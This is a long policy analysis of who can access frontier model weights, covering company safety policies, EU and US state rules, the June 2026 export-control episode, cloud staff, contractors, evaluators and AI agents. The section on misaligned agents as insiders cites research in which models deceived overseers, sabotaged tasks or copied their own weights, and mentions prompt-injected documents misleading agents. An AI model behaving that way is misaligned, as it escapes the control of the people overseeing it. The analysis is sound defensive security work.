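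Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. A developer that promises to limit access to weights "as appropriate" can authorize 20 people or 2,000 without breaking that promise. An auditor could test a promise that at most 50 people may copy the weights and that two others must approve each copy.

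Companies have reasons to keep some flexibility. A fixed limit on how many people have access could delay an urgent repair if the only engineer who understands the fault lacks access. Publishing the exact rules might also help attackers plan around them. But a developer could give the precise figures to an independent auditor and publish only whether it met them.

Few companies described having anyone who could check their safeguards. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having such an executive. Its policy assigns the job to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy and receives reports of violations. Under the 2026 version, this officer and the chief executive also approve the risk reports, so the person responsible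 for the safeguards helps decide whether they are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those from other developers.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The scoring also involved judgment and measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The grades date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Anthropic, however, recorded in its changelog that it had narrowed its promise on insiders, and explained why.

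### After the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environment after the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not say how many people lost access or whether the change affected access to weights. The reduction could also limit AI agents that work through an employee's account.

After Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic reported more thorough monitoring and stronger protection for the environments where it trains and tests models. It also set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. None of these changes newly limits which employees may use the weights, although better monitoring could help the company notice an employee who misuses them.

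## What do governments require, and can they decide which employees have access?

The European Union has the most detailed official rules on access to model weights, but it lets each developer decide which people get access. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The Commission lets companies that sign the Code rely on it to show that they comply, while companies that don't sign must show it some other way.

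The Code's security appendix, as reproduced by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, tells signatories how to treat the weights of unreleased models. Several provisions concern personnel:

- The developer prevents unnecessary access by "explicitly authorising only required software and persons". It enforces this with multi-factor authentication and checks the authorizations at least every six months.
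- It limits the number of people with "non-hardened interface-access", meaning access through software without protections such as output limits.
- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" permission to read or change the weights, or the systems that manage access to them.
- It trains staff to recognize and report insider threats, and periodically tests the integrity of its personnel.

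The Code requires background checks on people who have access to the weights and on those who "might reasonably obtain" it, such as an engineer who can request a four-hour grant or an administrator who edits the access list. It also requires a registry of every device and location that stores the weights.

But the appendix gives no maximum number of people, does not mention a second approver, and sets no time limit on permissions. Checks every six months are also fairly infrequent. In the earlier example of 200 eligible employees, about 20 outdated permissions would build up before each check.

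These gaps may narrow without changes to the Code. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe approval by a second person, a regulator could argue that a developer without it falls short of the state of the art.

The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers and senior researchers. Anthropic signed the Code, although its ASL-3 standard excludes attacks by insiders who can request access to the weights. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well-resourced an insider developers must be able to stop. It does so for outside attackers who don't work for a state, describing a team comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million.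 A developer can therefore carry out the background checks and training without claiming that they would stop a determined engineer.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed too, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025), but it still has to obey the AI Act. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so it may stop covering a developer's older models as open-weight models improve.

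The Commission has been able to request information, access models and recall them since August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could therefore ask a developer how many people have non-hardened access. No such request appears to be public, and any answer might remain confidential.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks.

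SB 53 leaves developers to decide who may have access, but it penalizes a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company writes that two people must approve every copy of the weights, it is legally required to follow that rule until it changes the framework, though it can avoid this duty by writing a vaguer rule.

The law is also weak on reporting theft. Unauthorized access to or removal of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. That provision would not require a report if an engineer copied a model but nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone. By contrast, signatories of the EU Code must make an initial report within five days of learning that weights have been stolen.

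New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach and also relies on published frameworks. Neither state prescribes an access list, a headcount or a second approver.

### When access counts as an export

US export law can restrict an employee's access to technology because of their nationality. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies need a license before they go abroad. If a company in the United States releases one of these technologies to a foreign employee in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export.

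A foreign person, for this purpose, is broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that a foreign person's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian.

The rule depends on what "release" means. In 2016 BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the technology. According to the essay, giving an employee the weights probably is a release, because the weights and the architecture together make up the working model. Sending the model a question probably isn't, because the user gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

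By the same reasoning, a foreign administrator who could decrypt the weights, but hasn't, has only potential access. A foreign researcher who fine-tunes a model through a permitted interface may never receive anything that counts as controlled technology. These results would seem strange to a security team, which has to restrict the administrator because of what they could do later, whereas export law, on this reading, applies to what the company has already revealed to them.

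The US government has also never settled how to control weights. A January 2025 rule would have created an export category for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The Harvard essay calls the rule rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government had no working rule on weights when it wanted to restrict a model in June 2026.

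### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

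On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter explicitly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties for violations but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, the Miami Herald reported.

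The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

An employer can check its own staff's nationality far more easily, because it has their immigration records. Anthropic did not describe how it applied the order internally, including whether foreign engineers had to stop working on the weights or lost only the ability to query the models. The letter referred to transfers of "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean either the weights or query access.

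Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted some of these people. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of June 26, which lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, which has more safeguards. Since both versions share one underlying model, the remaining restriction can have done little to protect the weights from Anthropic's own staff.

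Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, including for deemed exports. Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models and more joint research. None of the commitments in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) limits which employees may handle the weights.

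### Did Commerce have the power?

For two weeks, the US government required a group of a developer's employees to get its permission to use a model. Whether the law allowed this is much less clear.

One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers items that might end up with the military intelligence services of specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person, so even a British engineer in San Francisco needed a license. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process they believed the law required.

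BIS had also taken a different view of remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

Commerce's best counterargument is that a customer without access to the weights can still train an imitation on the model's answers. Anthropic itself had warned that foreign laboratories were doing this. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed export rule excludes compiled programs.

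This dispute is mainly about customers. The government would have a stronger case if it required a license only for foreign employees who receive the weights themselves. That could give it a say over each foreign engineer, because the company would have to apply for permission and an official could refuse. But Commerce would still have to identify a legal basis for controlling the weights, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the June letter had one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that individual enforcement decisions like this can start to work as a rule before anyone has written one.

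### Is nationality a good test?

Some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home or making it risky to return, and an employer might never find out. Nationality is also quick to check, while investigating someone's finances and contacts takes a long time. Both men in the recent US prosecutions of frontier AI developers' employees were foreign nationals, although two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens.

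Citizenship and residency status only roughly indicate who is under pressure. An engineer who becomes a US permanent resident is no longer a foreign person under export law, but their parents still live where they did before. A US citizen may have relatives in the same city, large debts or a grievance against the company. Edward Snowden was a US citizen with a security clearance when he leaked classified NSA documents.

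Suppose 200 people at a developer have access to the weights and half of them are foreign nationals. As in the earlier calculations, assume that one US citizen in a thousand is compromised each year, and that foreign nationals are five times as likely to be. The fivefold difference is invented and was chosen to favor nationality rules. The table shows the yearly chance that enough people are compromised to steal the weights.

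| Policy | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone with access can act alone | 45% |
| Vetting halves everyone's risk | 26% |
| US citizens replace all 100 foreign nationals | 18% |
| Nobody leaves, but dangerous actions need a second person | 12% |

Even on this assumption, requiring a second approver reduces the chance more than excluding every foreign national. Doing both would reduce it to 1.7 percent, so supporters of a nationality rule could fairly answer that the rule adds a lot. How much it adds depends on the invented figure for how much more likely foreign nationals are to be compromised. If they were only twice as likely, the second approver alone would reduce the chance to 3.7 percent, leaving much less risk for the nationality rule to remove.

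The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt. If a foreign intelligence service knows that only US citizens can reach the weights, it will try harder to recruit them. On the other hand, one government might recruit two of its nationals at the same company, who could then approve each other's requests. Choosing approvers at random from different teams would help prevent this, as it would with two Americans working together.

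If foreign nationals carried five times the risk, 99.5 percent of those excluded would still not have been compromised in a given year. Excluding them harms security as well as research. A pretraining engineer who loses access to the model may take their knowledge of training methods to a laboratory abroad. The remaining staff may include fewer people who understand the code well enough to review it. Someone who has lost their project because of their nationality might also be more willing to listen to a recruiter.

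A broad rule is hardest on employees from countries that pose little threat. The June letter, for example, treated a Canadian the same as a Russian. A rule limited to a few countries would exclude fewer people, but it could miss someone from one of those countries who had acquired another citizenship, because export law goes by the most recent one.

### What the state could learn about one person

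One week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed a memorandum that pointed toward individual vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* also describes this effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not let officials remove an employee from a developer's access list, and it does not describe what the vetting would involve. The deadline passed on October 3, 2026, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting program for AI developers.

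The government could still contribute knowledge of foreign intelligence operations that employers lack. A company can check an applicant's degrees, references and criminal record, but it usually can't tell that a consultant who keeps inviting an engineer to conferences works for a foreign intelligence service. A counterintelligence agency might know this because it has seen the same consultant approach people elsewhere. It could warn the engineer before anything happened, and would have reason to do so whatever the engineer's nationality.

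For this purpose, sharing intelligence may be more useful than vetting each employee once, because a recruiter can approach an engineer months after the engineer passes a check. The memorandum lists threat intelligence as another kind of help, so an agency could describe current recruitment methods to a developer without judging any of the developer's staff.

Requiring security clearances would be stricter. In the US, an agency investigates a person before giving them access to classified information, and normally only citizens qualify, so requiring a clearance for weights would combine individual vetting with a nationality rule. It would also need a new legal arrangement, because a private company's weights are not classified merely because they are valuable.

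A developer that adopted either kind of vetting would have to decide what to do when the government objects to an employee but won't say why. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal their evidence without exposing a source. The employee then can't correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name, and the employer can't tell a serious warning from a vague suspicion. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it had to guess at the government's concern from what officials had told it verbally. A partial solution would be to let a few cleared security staff at the company see the evidence, and to let the employee appeal to someone outside the agency that objected.

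The government can also influence access as a customer. The memorandum tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such a contract, a developer might need an official's consent before its own engineers could change the model's weights, but this requirement would not prevent an engineer from copying them.

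## Do the limits cover contractors, cloud staff, outside evaluators and AI agents?

An accurate list of a developer's authorized employees can still omit many of the people and programs that can access the weights. The servers often belong to a cloud company, whose staff maintain them. Contractors and outside evaluators work with the models but have other employers. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, write much of the code and can run experiments.

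### The people who run the servers

A technician in a cloud company's data center can remove a drive from a server, though the drive alone is useless if the developer encrypted the weights. The technician could also try to read the decrypted weights from a running server's memory, given specialist equipment and enough time.

A hypervisor operator doesn't have to enter the building to reach the weights. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and gives each a share of the memory. Unless the hardware prevents it, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual computer on the machine, including any decrypted weights. The developer's approval system would never receive a request, because the hypervisor runs at a lower level than that system. Senior managers at the cloud company may have no login of their own, but they can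 give orders to people who do.

Suppose 20 of a developer's employees can copy the weights, and 120 technicians and administrators at its cloud providers can reach the machines. At the earlier rate of one compromise per thousand people a year, the chance that at least one of the 140 is compromised is 13 percent, compared with 2 percent for the employees alone. But a compromised technician still has to get the weights out in readable form. If encryption and isolation stop nine in ten attempts by cloud staff, the chance of a theft by either group falls to about 3 percent. Better isolation would therefore help the developer a lot, even if its cloud providers never cut their staff. Confidential computing is the main candidate, despite the gaps that remained in early 2026.

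Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its outside partners must have security controls equivalent to its own. These include multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based permissions, audit logs, penetration testing (simulated attacks), protection against insiders and approval controls for access to deployed models. Anthropic did not specify who gives that approval. If a manager at the cloud company can approve a technician's request, Anthropic may learn about it only from the logs, if at all. The technician faces much the same check as an Anthropic engineer if Anthropic has to agree first. Google Cloud offers customers this right to approve access in advance, except during outages.

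### Are cloud staff insiders?

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic commits to strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but not against insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A critic and an Anthropic employee disagreed publicly online about whether this exclusion applies to cloud staff.

The critic argued that "insiders" means people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including its contractors, so staff and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are outsiders. If an executive at one of these companies gave its espionage team access to the machines, the team would count as an attacker that the standard covers. The critic thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies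 would think such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent.

The employee first replied that the exclusion covers this threat, because Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their employer. The critic objected that this would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The employee then explained that the exclusion was meant to cover people with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. The promise would therefore cover cloud staff who can touch the machines but lack that authorization. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

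By then, the two disagreed more about whether Anthropic is keeping the promise than about whether it covers a data center technician. Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon, they pointed out, designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can reach customer data, and the security company NCC Group had found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of breaking into hardware.

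The standard's wording supports the critic's view of whom it covers. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the phrase "internal employees". Anthropic also has to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would achieve little if everyone working there were exempt. But outsiders can't tell whether a technician could actually steal the weights, because Anthropic does not appear to have published its assessment of its partners' controls.

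### One contractor's login

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company confirmed on April 22 that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. It had not detected any compromise of its own systems.

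Most of the details come from an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Members of a private online forum reached Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release. They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group found Mythos by guessing its web address. The Decoder adds that they used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup, and that they gave the model harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

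The contractor had permission to work with Anthropic models. Raluca Saceanu, head of the security company SmartTech, therefore thought this was probably a misuse of access rather than a conventional hack, according to The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. If these accounts are right, the contractor's login worked for more models than the job required, and other people could use it. Least privilege would have prevented the first problem, because an account without permission to use a model can't use it even if someone guesses its address.

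None of these reports describes a theft of weights. The group could send questions to a model on someone else's servers, and Anthropic could end that access by canceling the login, but canceling a login wouldn't stop someone from using a copied weight file. The case is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's two-party control, which protects the weights. But a developer that gives contractors access to weights needs to require the same security keys, approved devices and expiring permissions as it does for its own engineers. It also depends on the contractor's employer to report promptly when someone leaves or changes jobs, since that person won't appear in the developer's staff records.

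### Which evaluators need the weights?

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present RUSI's matrix of access and risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts and had support from Google. They use three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model text and sees its answers. Grey-box access can add the model's scores for possible next tokens, selected activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the full weights, architecture and training data.

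Hurel and colleagues list the main kinds of outside tests separately from the kinds of access, so matching them in the table involves some judgment.

| What the evaluator wants to learn | Access that may be enough | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them? | Queries to the finished system | No |
| How much does the model help people with a harmful task? | Queries, perhaps to a version without safeguards | No |
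| Does the model have dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal? | Queries and fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Usually not |
| Does the model pursue goals its developer did not intend? | Queries, its raw reasoning and selected activations | Sometimes |
| How do the model's internal parts produce its behavior? | Full access to weights and activations | Yes |

Evaluators have good reasons to ask for more than the ability to query a model. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that testers who see only a model's answers may misidentify the causes of those answers. Even white-box evaluation, which examines a model's internals, doesn't require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. An evaluator could run code on the developer's capped server or work in the developer's isolated room, and would then count toward RAND's limits of 100 and 50 people like any employee.

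Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator can read the model's internals. They rate it as medium when the evaluator can only send queries, which someone could use to train an imitation, and also when the evaluator can change the internals. This last rating seems low if the evaluator writes the code that makes the changes, since code that can change weights can usually read them. They describe their ratings as indicative, and their main concern about letting evaluators change the internals is tampering.

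Model weights can leak when outsiders receive the files themselves, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying software and model, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The EU Code directs developers to authorize only the people they need, but signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of "sufficient". A developer could cite security to refuse access that an evaluator needs, or an evaluator could ask for the full weights when a fine-tuning service would be enough.

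For any access a developer grants to an evaluator, Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the evaluator's staff, logging sessions, making credentials expire automatically and looking for dormant evaluation accounts. The last two matter particularly for outsiders, because their accounts may stay open after the evaluation ends unless someone is responsible for closing them.

### Evaluators inside the building

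In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. These evaluators will increase the number of people with access to weights if they run their own code on the weights, as researchers do, but not if they only attend meetings, read internal test results and query unreleased models.

Adding a few outside evaluators to the list of people who can copy the weights raises the risk by a noticeable proportion only if the list is short. If 20 employees can copy the weights and five evaluators receive the same permission, the chance of at least one compromised person rises from 2.0 to 2.5 percent a year. But evaluators probably don't need that permission. To check whether a developer controls copying, they need the approval records, the access list and the right to question staff.

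Embedded evaluators could also work at several developers in turn. This would help them compare practices, but an attacker who recruited one of them might reach more than one company's models. Each developer would need to issue separate accounts and devices and revoke the evaluator's access when the assignment ends.

It would be better for embedded evaluators to check a random sample of approvals after the fact than to act as second approvers. They might approve requests well, because neither the requester nor the requester's manager controls their career. But anyone who approves access every day becomes part of the system they are supposed to assess, and would find it hard to report that the approvers were careless.

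### An identity for every agent

An AI agent that runs training jobs needs many of the permissions an engineer would need, such as starting programs, reading saved versions of the model, writing new ones and inspecting logs. It therefore needs an identity with those permissions, much as an ordinary training program needs a service account. But the agent decides what to do next instead of following fixed steps, so the developer can't predict exactly how it will use its permissions by reviewing its program in advance.

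AI agents already do a lot of this work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for internal coding a hundredfold in six months.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it work through an employee's account. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, even if its task requires only one folder, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two took an action. Giving each agent a separate identity solves both problems, provided the developer also records who is responsible for the agent. If an agent copies the wrong file, the security team needs to know who started it, what its task was and who can stop it.

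Separate identities create a problem when several people share an agent. An employee who isn't allowed to read the weights could ask a training agent that has access to read them on the employee's behalf. To prevent this, the system should allow an action only if both the agent and the person instructing it have permission. When one agent assigns work to another, this rule has to cover the original person and every agent in the chain, or the employee could get around it by asking through an intermediary.

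The same principle applies to approval by a second person. If Alice directs an agent, the agent's request counts as hers, so neither she nor another agent working for her can approve it. The approval system therefore has to link each agent to the person who directs it, just as it has to link an administrator's two accounts to one person.

### One person, fifty agents

One engineer can direct many agents, which makes a limit on the number of people less informative. A developer could stay within RAND's cap of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights and still have 5,000 additional identities to manage if each person directed 50 agents. An attacker who takes over one engineer's account might also gain control of that engineer's 50 agents, which can run overnight.

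Adding 5,000 to *N* in the earlier formula would be misleading, because the formula assumes that each person is compromised independently. If all the agents use the same model, one flaw in it could affect every agent, and one hidden instruction in a document they all read could mislead many of them. For agents, it is more useful to limit what each identity can do and how much data they can send out in total.

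If each of the 5,000 agents makes four requests a day and people have to approve every one, reviewers have 20,000 requests to check each day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people. If each engineer instead submits two batches of work a day, with fixed permissions for the agents in each batch, reviewers have only 200 requests. They could spend five minutes on each and finish in about 17 hours of combined work.

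For a batch of jobs, the reviewer would approve which saved versions the agents may use, which reviewed interface they must use, how much data may come out and when the permission ends. The agents could then start, stop and adjust their jobs within those limits without asking. They would need new human approval to make a full copy, run unreviewed code outside the capped server or change anyone's access, including their own. An AI reviewer could reject bad requests earlier, but for the reasons already given, it should not be able to grant any.

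This arrangement slows work somewhat. An agent that needs another saved version at 2 a.m. has to wait or work on something else. That delay seems reasonable when the request would widen access to a frontier model's weights, but it would be much harder to justify for a small model that the developer plans to publish anyway.

### Is a misaligned agent an insider?

Most definitions of an insider refer to people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap. The memo comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly pursue goals of their own. It reduces insider risk to two elements, authorized access and actions that can cause damage, whether intentionally or not. Both can apply to an AI model, so the memo calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from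 employees.

Insider risk includes mistakes, so an agent that emails a secret file to the wrong address is an insider risk whether or not it has intentions. On harm that looks deliberate, Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models tried to deceive their overseers, sabotage tasks or copy their own weights. They recommend testing each model in the circumstances where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding controls for anything that testing and monitoring miss. They also want organizations to define in advance which behavior would make a model lose its access.

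The evidence has limits, some of which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Much of it comes from artificial tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behavior, and a model that misbehaves in those tests won't necessarily do so at work. The memo also concerns US government agencies that use AI models, many of them in classified settings, and makes no recommendation about who may access weights at a developer. Its argument applies to developers by a fairly close analogy, because an agent that helps train a model may need permission to read that model's weights.

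Calling agents "functionally indistinguishable" from insiders overstates the similarity. A background check or the threat of prison may influence an employee, but not a model. But a developer can run thousands of tests on a model before giving it access, record everything it does and withdraw its permissions in seconds, none of which it could reasonably do to a person. Treating agents as insiders therefore helps the developer decide which permissions to give them, but it can't simply add them to its staff vetting program.

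A developer first has to know which models it is running and what they can reach. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an inventory of all internally used models, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers trained to misbehave. The company would assess each model's access to internal systems, such as those for training, and what could happen if the model became an insider threat. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included such a list but grouped models by name, so a modified version could share an entry with the public one. This is too coarse for access decisions, because a researcher's version without safeguards shouldn't have the same permissions as the version that answers customers.

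The law adds little pressure to keep such records. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law that addresses the internal use of frontier models, but Transformer reports that none of these laws sets a minimum standard for managing the risks of that use. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. If a plan doesn't cover which agents can read the weights, the auditor will have nothing to check on that point.

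## What do access limits cost researchers?

When researchers must ask permission to use a model's weights, they lose time waiting for an answer, and the colleagues who approve requests lose time reading them. That time is easy to count, but an experiment that nobody tried because asking was too much trouble leaves no record. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of both the costs and the benefits varied widely. No frontier developer appears to have published figures on its research before and after it restricted access to weights.

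### A week of requests

Suppose 100 researchers each make five access requests a week, and each request takes 15 minutes of waiting for the researcher and three minutes of work for an approver. The 500 requests then take up to 125 hours of waiting and 25 hours of approving, which together are up to 3.75 percent of the group's time if everyone works 40 hours a week. The real loss is probably smaller, because people can read results or write code while they wait. If they use half the waiting time well, the total falls from 150 hours to 87.5.

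The three minutes don't include the time an approver needs to get back into their own work. If that takes another ten minutes, 500 interruptions add 83 hours, more than three times as long as the approving itself. Developers say that switching between tasks is one of the main difficulties in reviewing code, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). Approvers could answer all requests at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., but some researchers would then wait for hours.

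It is usually better to reduce the number of requests. The table compares three ways of doing so:

- With batching, each researcher combines the week's requests into two, and each takes an approver five minutes.
- With pre-approval, the developer reviews common tasks once, such as running a standard test on a saved version of the model. Software then lets through the 60 percent of requests that match.
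- With a permitted interface, 80 of the 100 researchers no longer need to ask, but the interface slows all their work by 1 percent.

| Arrangement | Requests | Hours waiting | Hours approving | Hours lost to slower tools | Total hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request separate | 500 | 125 | 25 | 0 | 150 |
| Batching | 200 | 50 | 17 | 0 | 67 |
| Pre-approval | 200 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
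| Permitted interface | 100 | 25 | 5 | 32 | 62 |
| Interface and pre-approval | 40 | 10 | 2 | 32 | 44 |

Each change cuts the total by more than half. The interface removes the most waiting, but if it slowed the 80 researchers by 4 percent instead of 1, the total would be 158 hours, and they would be better off asking every time. The table leaves out the cost of building the interface.

### What software firms have measured

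The closest measurements come from code review, and they suggest that a 15-minute wait is optimistic. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a median time from submission to acceptance of less than four hours at Google and less than 24 hours in eight large open-source projects. If access requests took four hours, the 500 requests would add up to 2,000 hours of waiting, half the group's working week, although nobody would sit idle for that long. An access request should be faster than a code review because the requester rarely has to revise anything.

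Firms also accept slow code reviews. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, and engineers at Meta start to find a review slow after about 24 hours, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). People who write research software may be more similar to AI researchers. Most of those surveyed in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) got a first response in less than a week, and 84 percent spent up to five hours a week reviewing other people's code.

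Three minutes per request may also be too low an estimate of an approver's time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a study that found developers at Google spend 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. At the median of four reviews a week, that is about 48 minutes each. Most access requests are simpler, but a request to run new code on the weights requires a code review. If one request in ten requires one, those 50 take reviewers 40 hours, while the other 450 take 22.5 hours at three minutes each. An AI developer in this position would save more of its reviewers' time by reducing the amount of new code that needs review than by speeding up routine approvals.

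Much of the delay in code review is time when nobody is reviewing. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) examined 569,914 reviews and found idle time both before the first response and after acceptance. An access system can avoid the second delay by granting permission as soon as someone approves a request, and reminders can shorten the first. In the randomized trial described in *Nudge* (2020), software identified 12,356 overdue code changes in 147 repositories over nine months and sent reminders about 8,500 of them, chosen at random. The reminders reduced the average time a change stayed open by about 60 percent. But reminders also put pressure on approvers, who should not feel pushed to grant access to weights.

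Reviews also go faster when the change is small, the queue is short and the reviewer is experienced, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). Experience may be scarce at an AI developer. *Code Review as Decision-Making* cites research suggesting that people can take up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 writes that it grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. By then about 70 percent of the staff had been there for less time than the engineer, so most employees may still have been learning to review well.

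Choosing approvers from other teams makes collusion harder, but approval takes longer. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that involving several teams in a code review improves quality but makes the review significantly longer.

### Debugging and the experiments nobody runs

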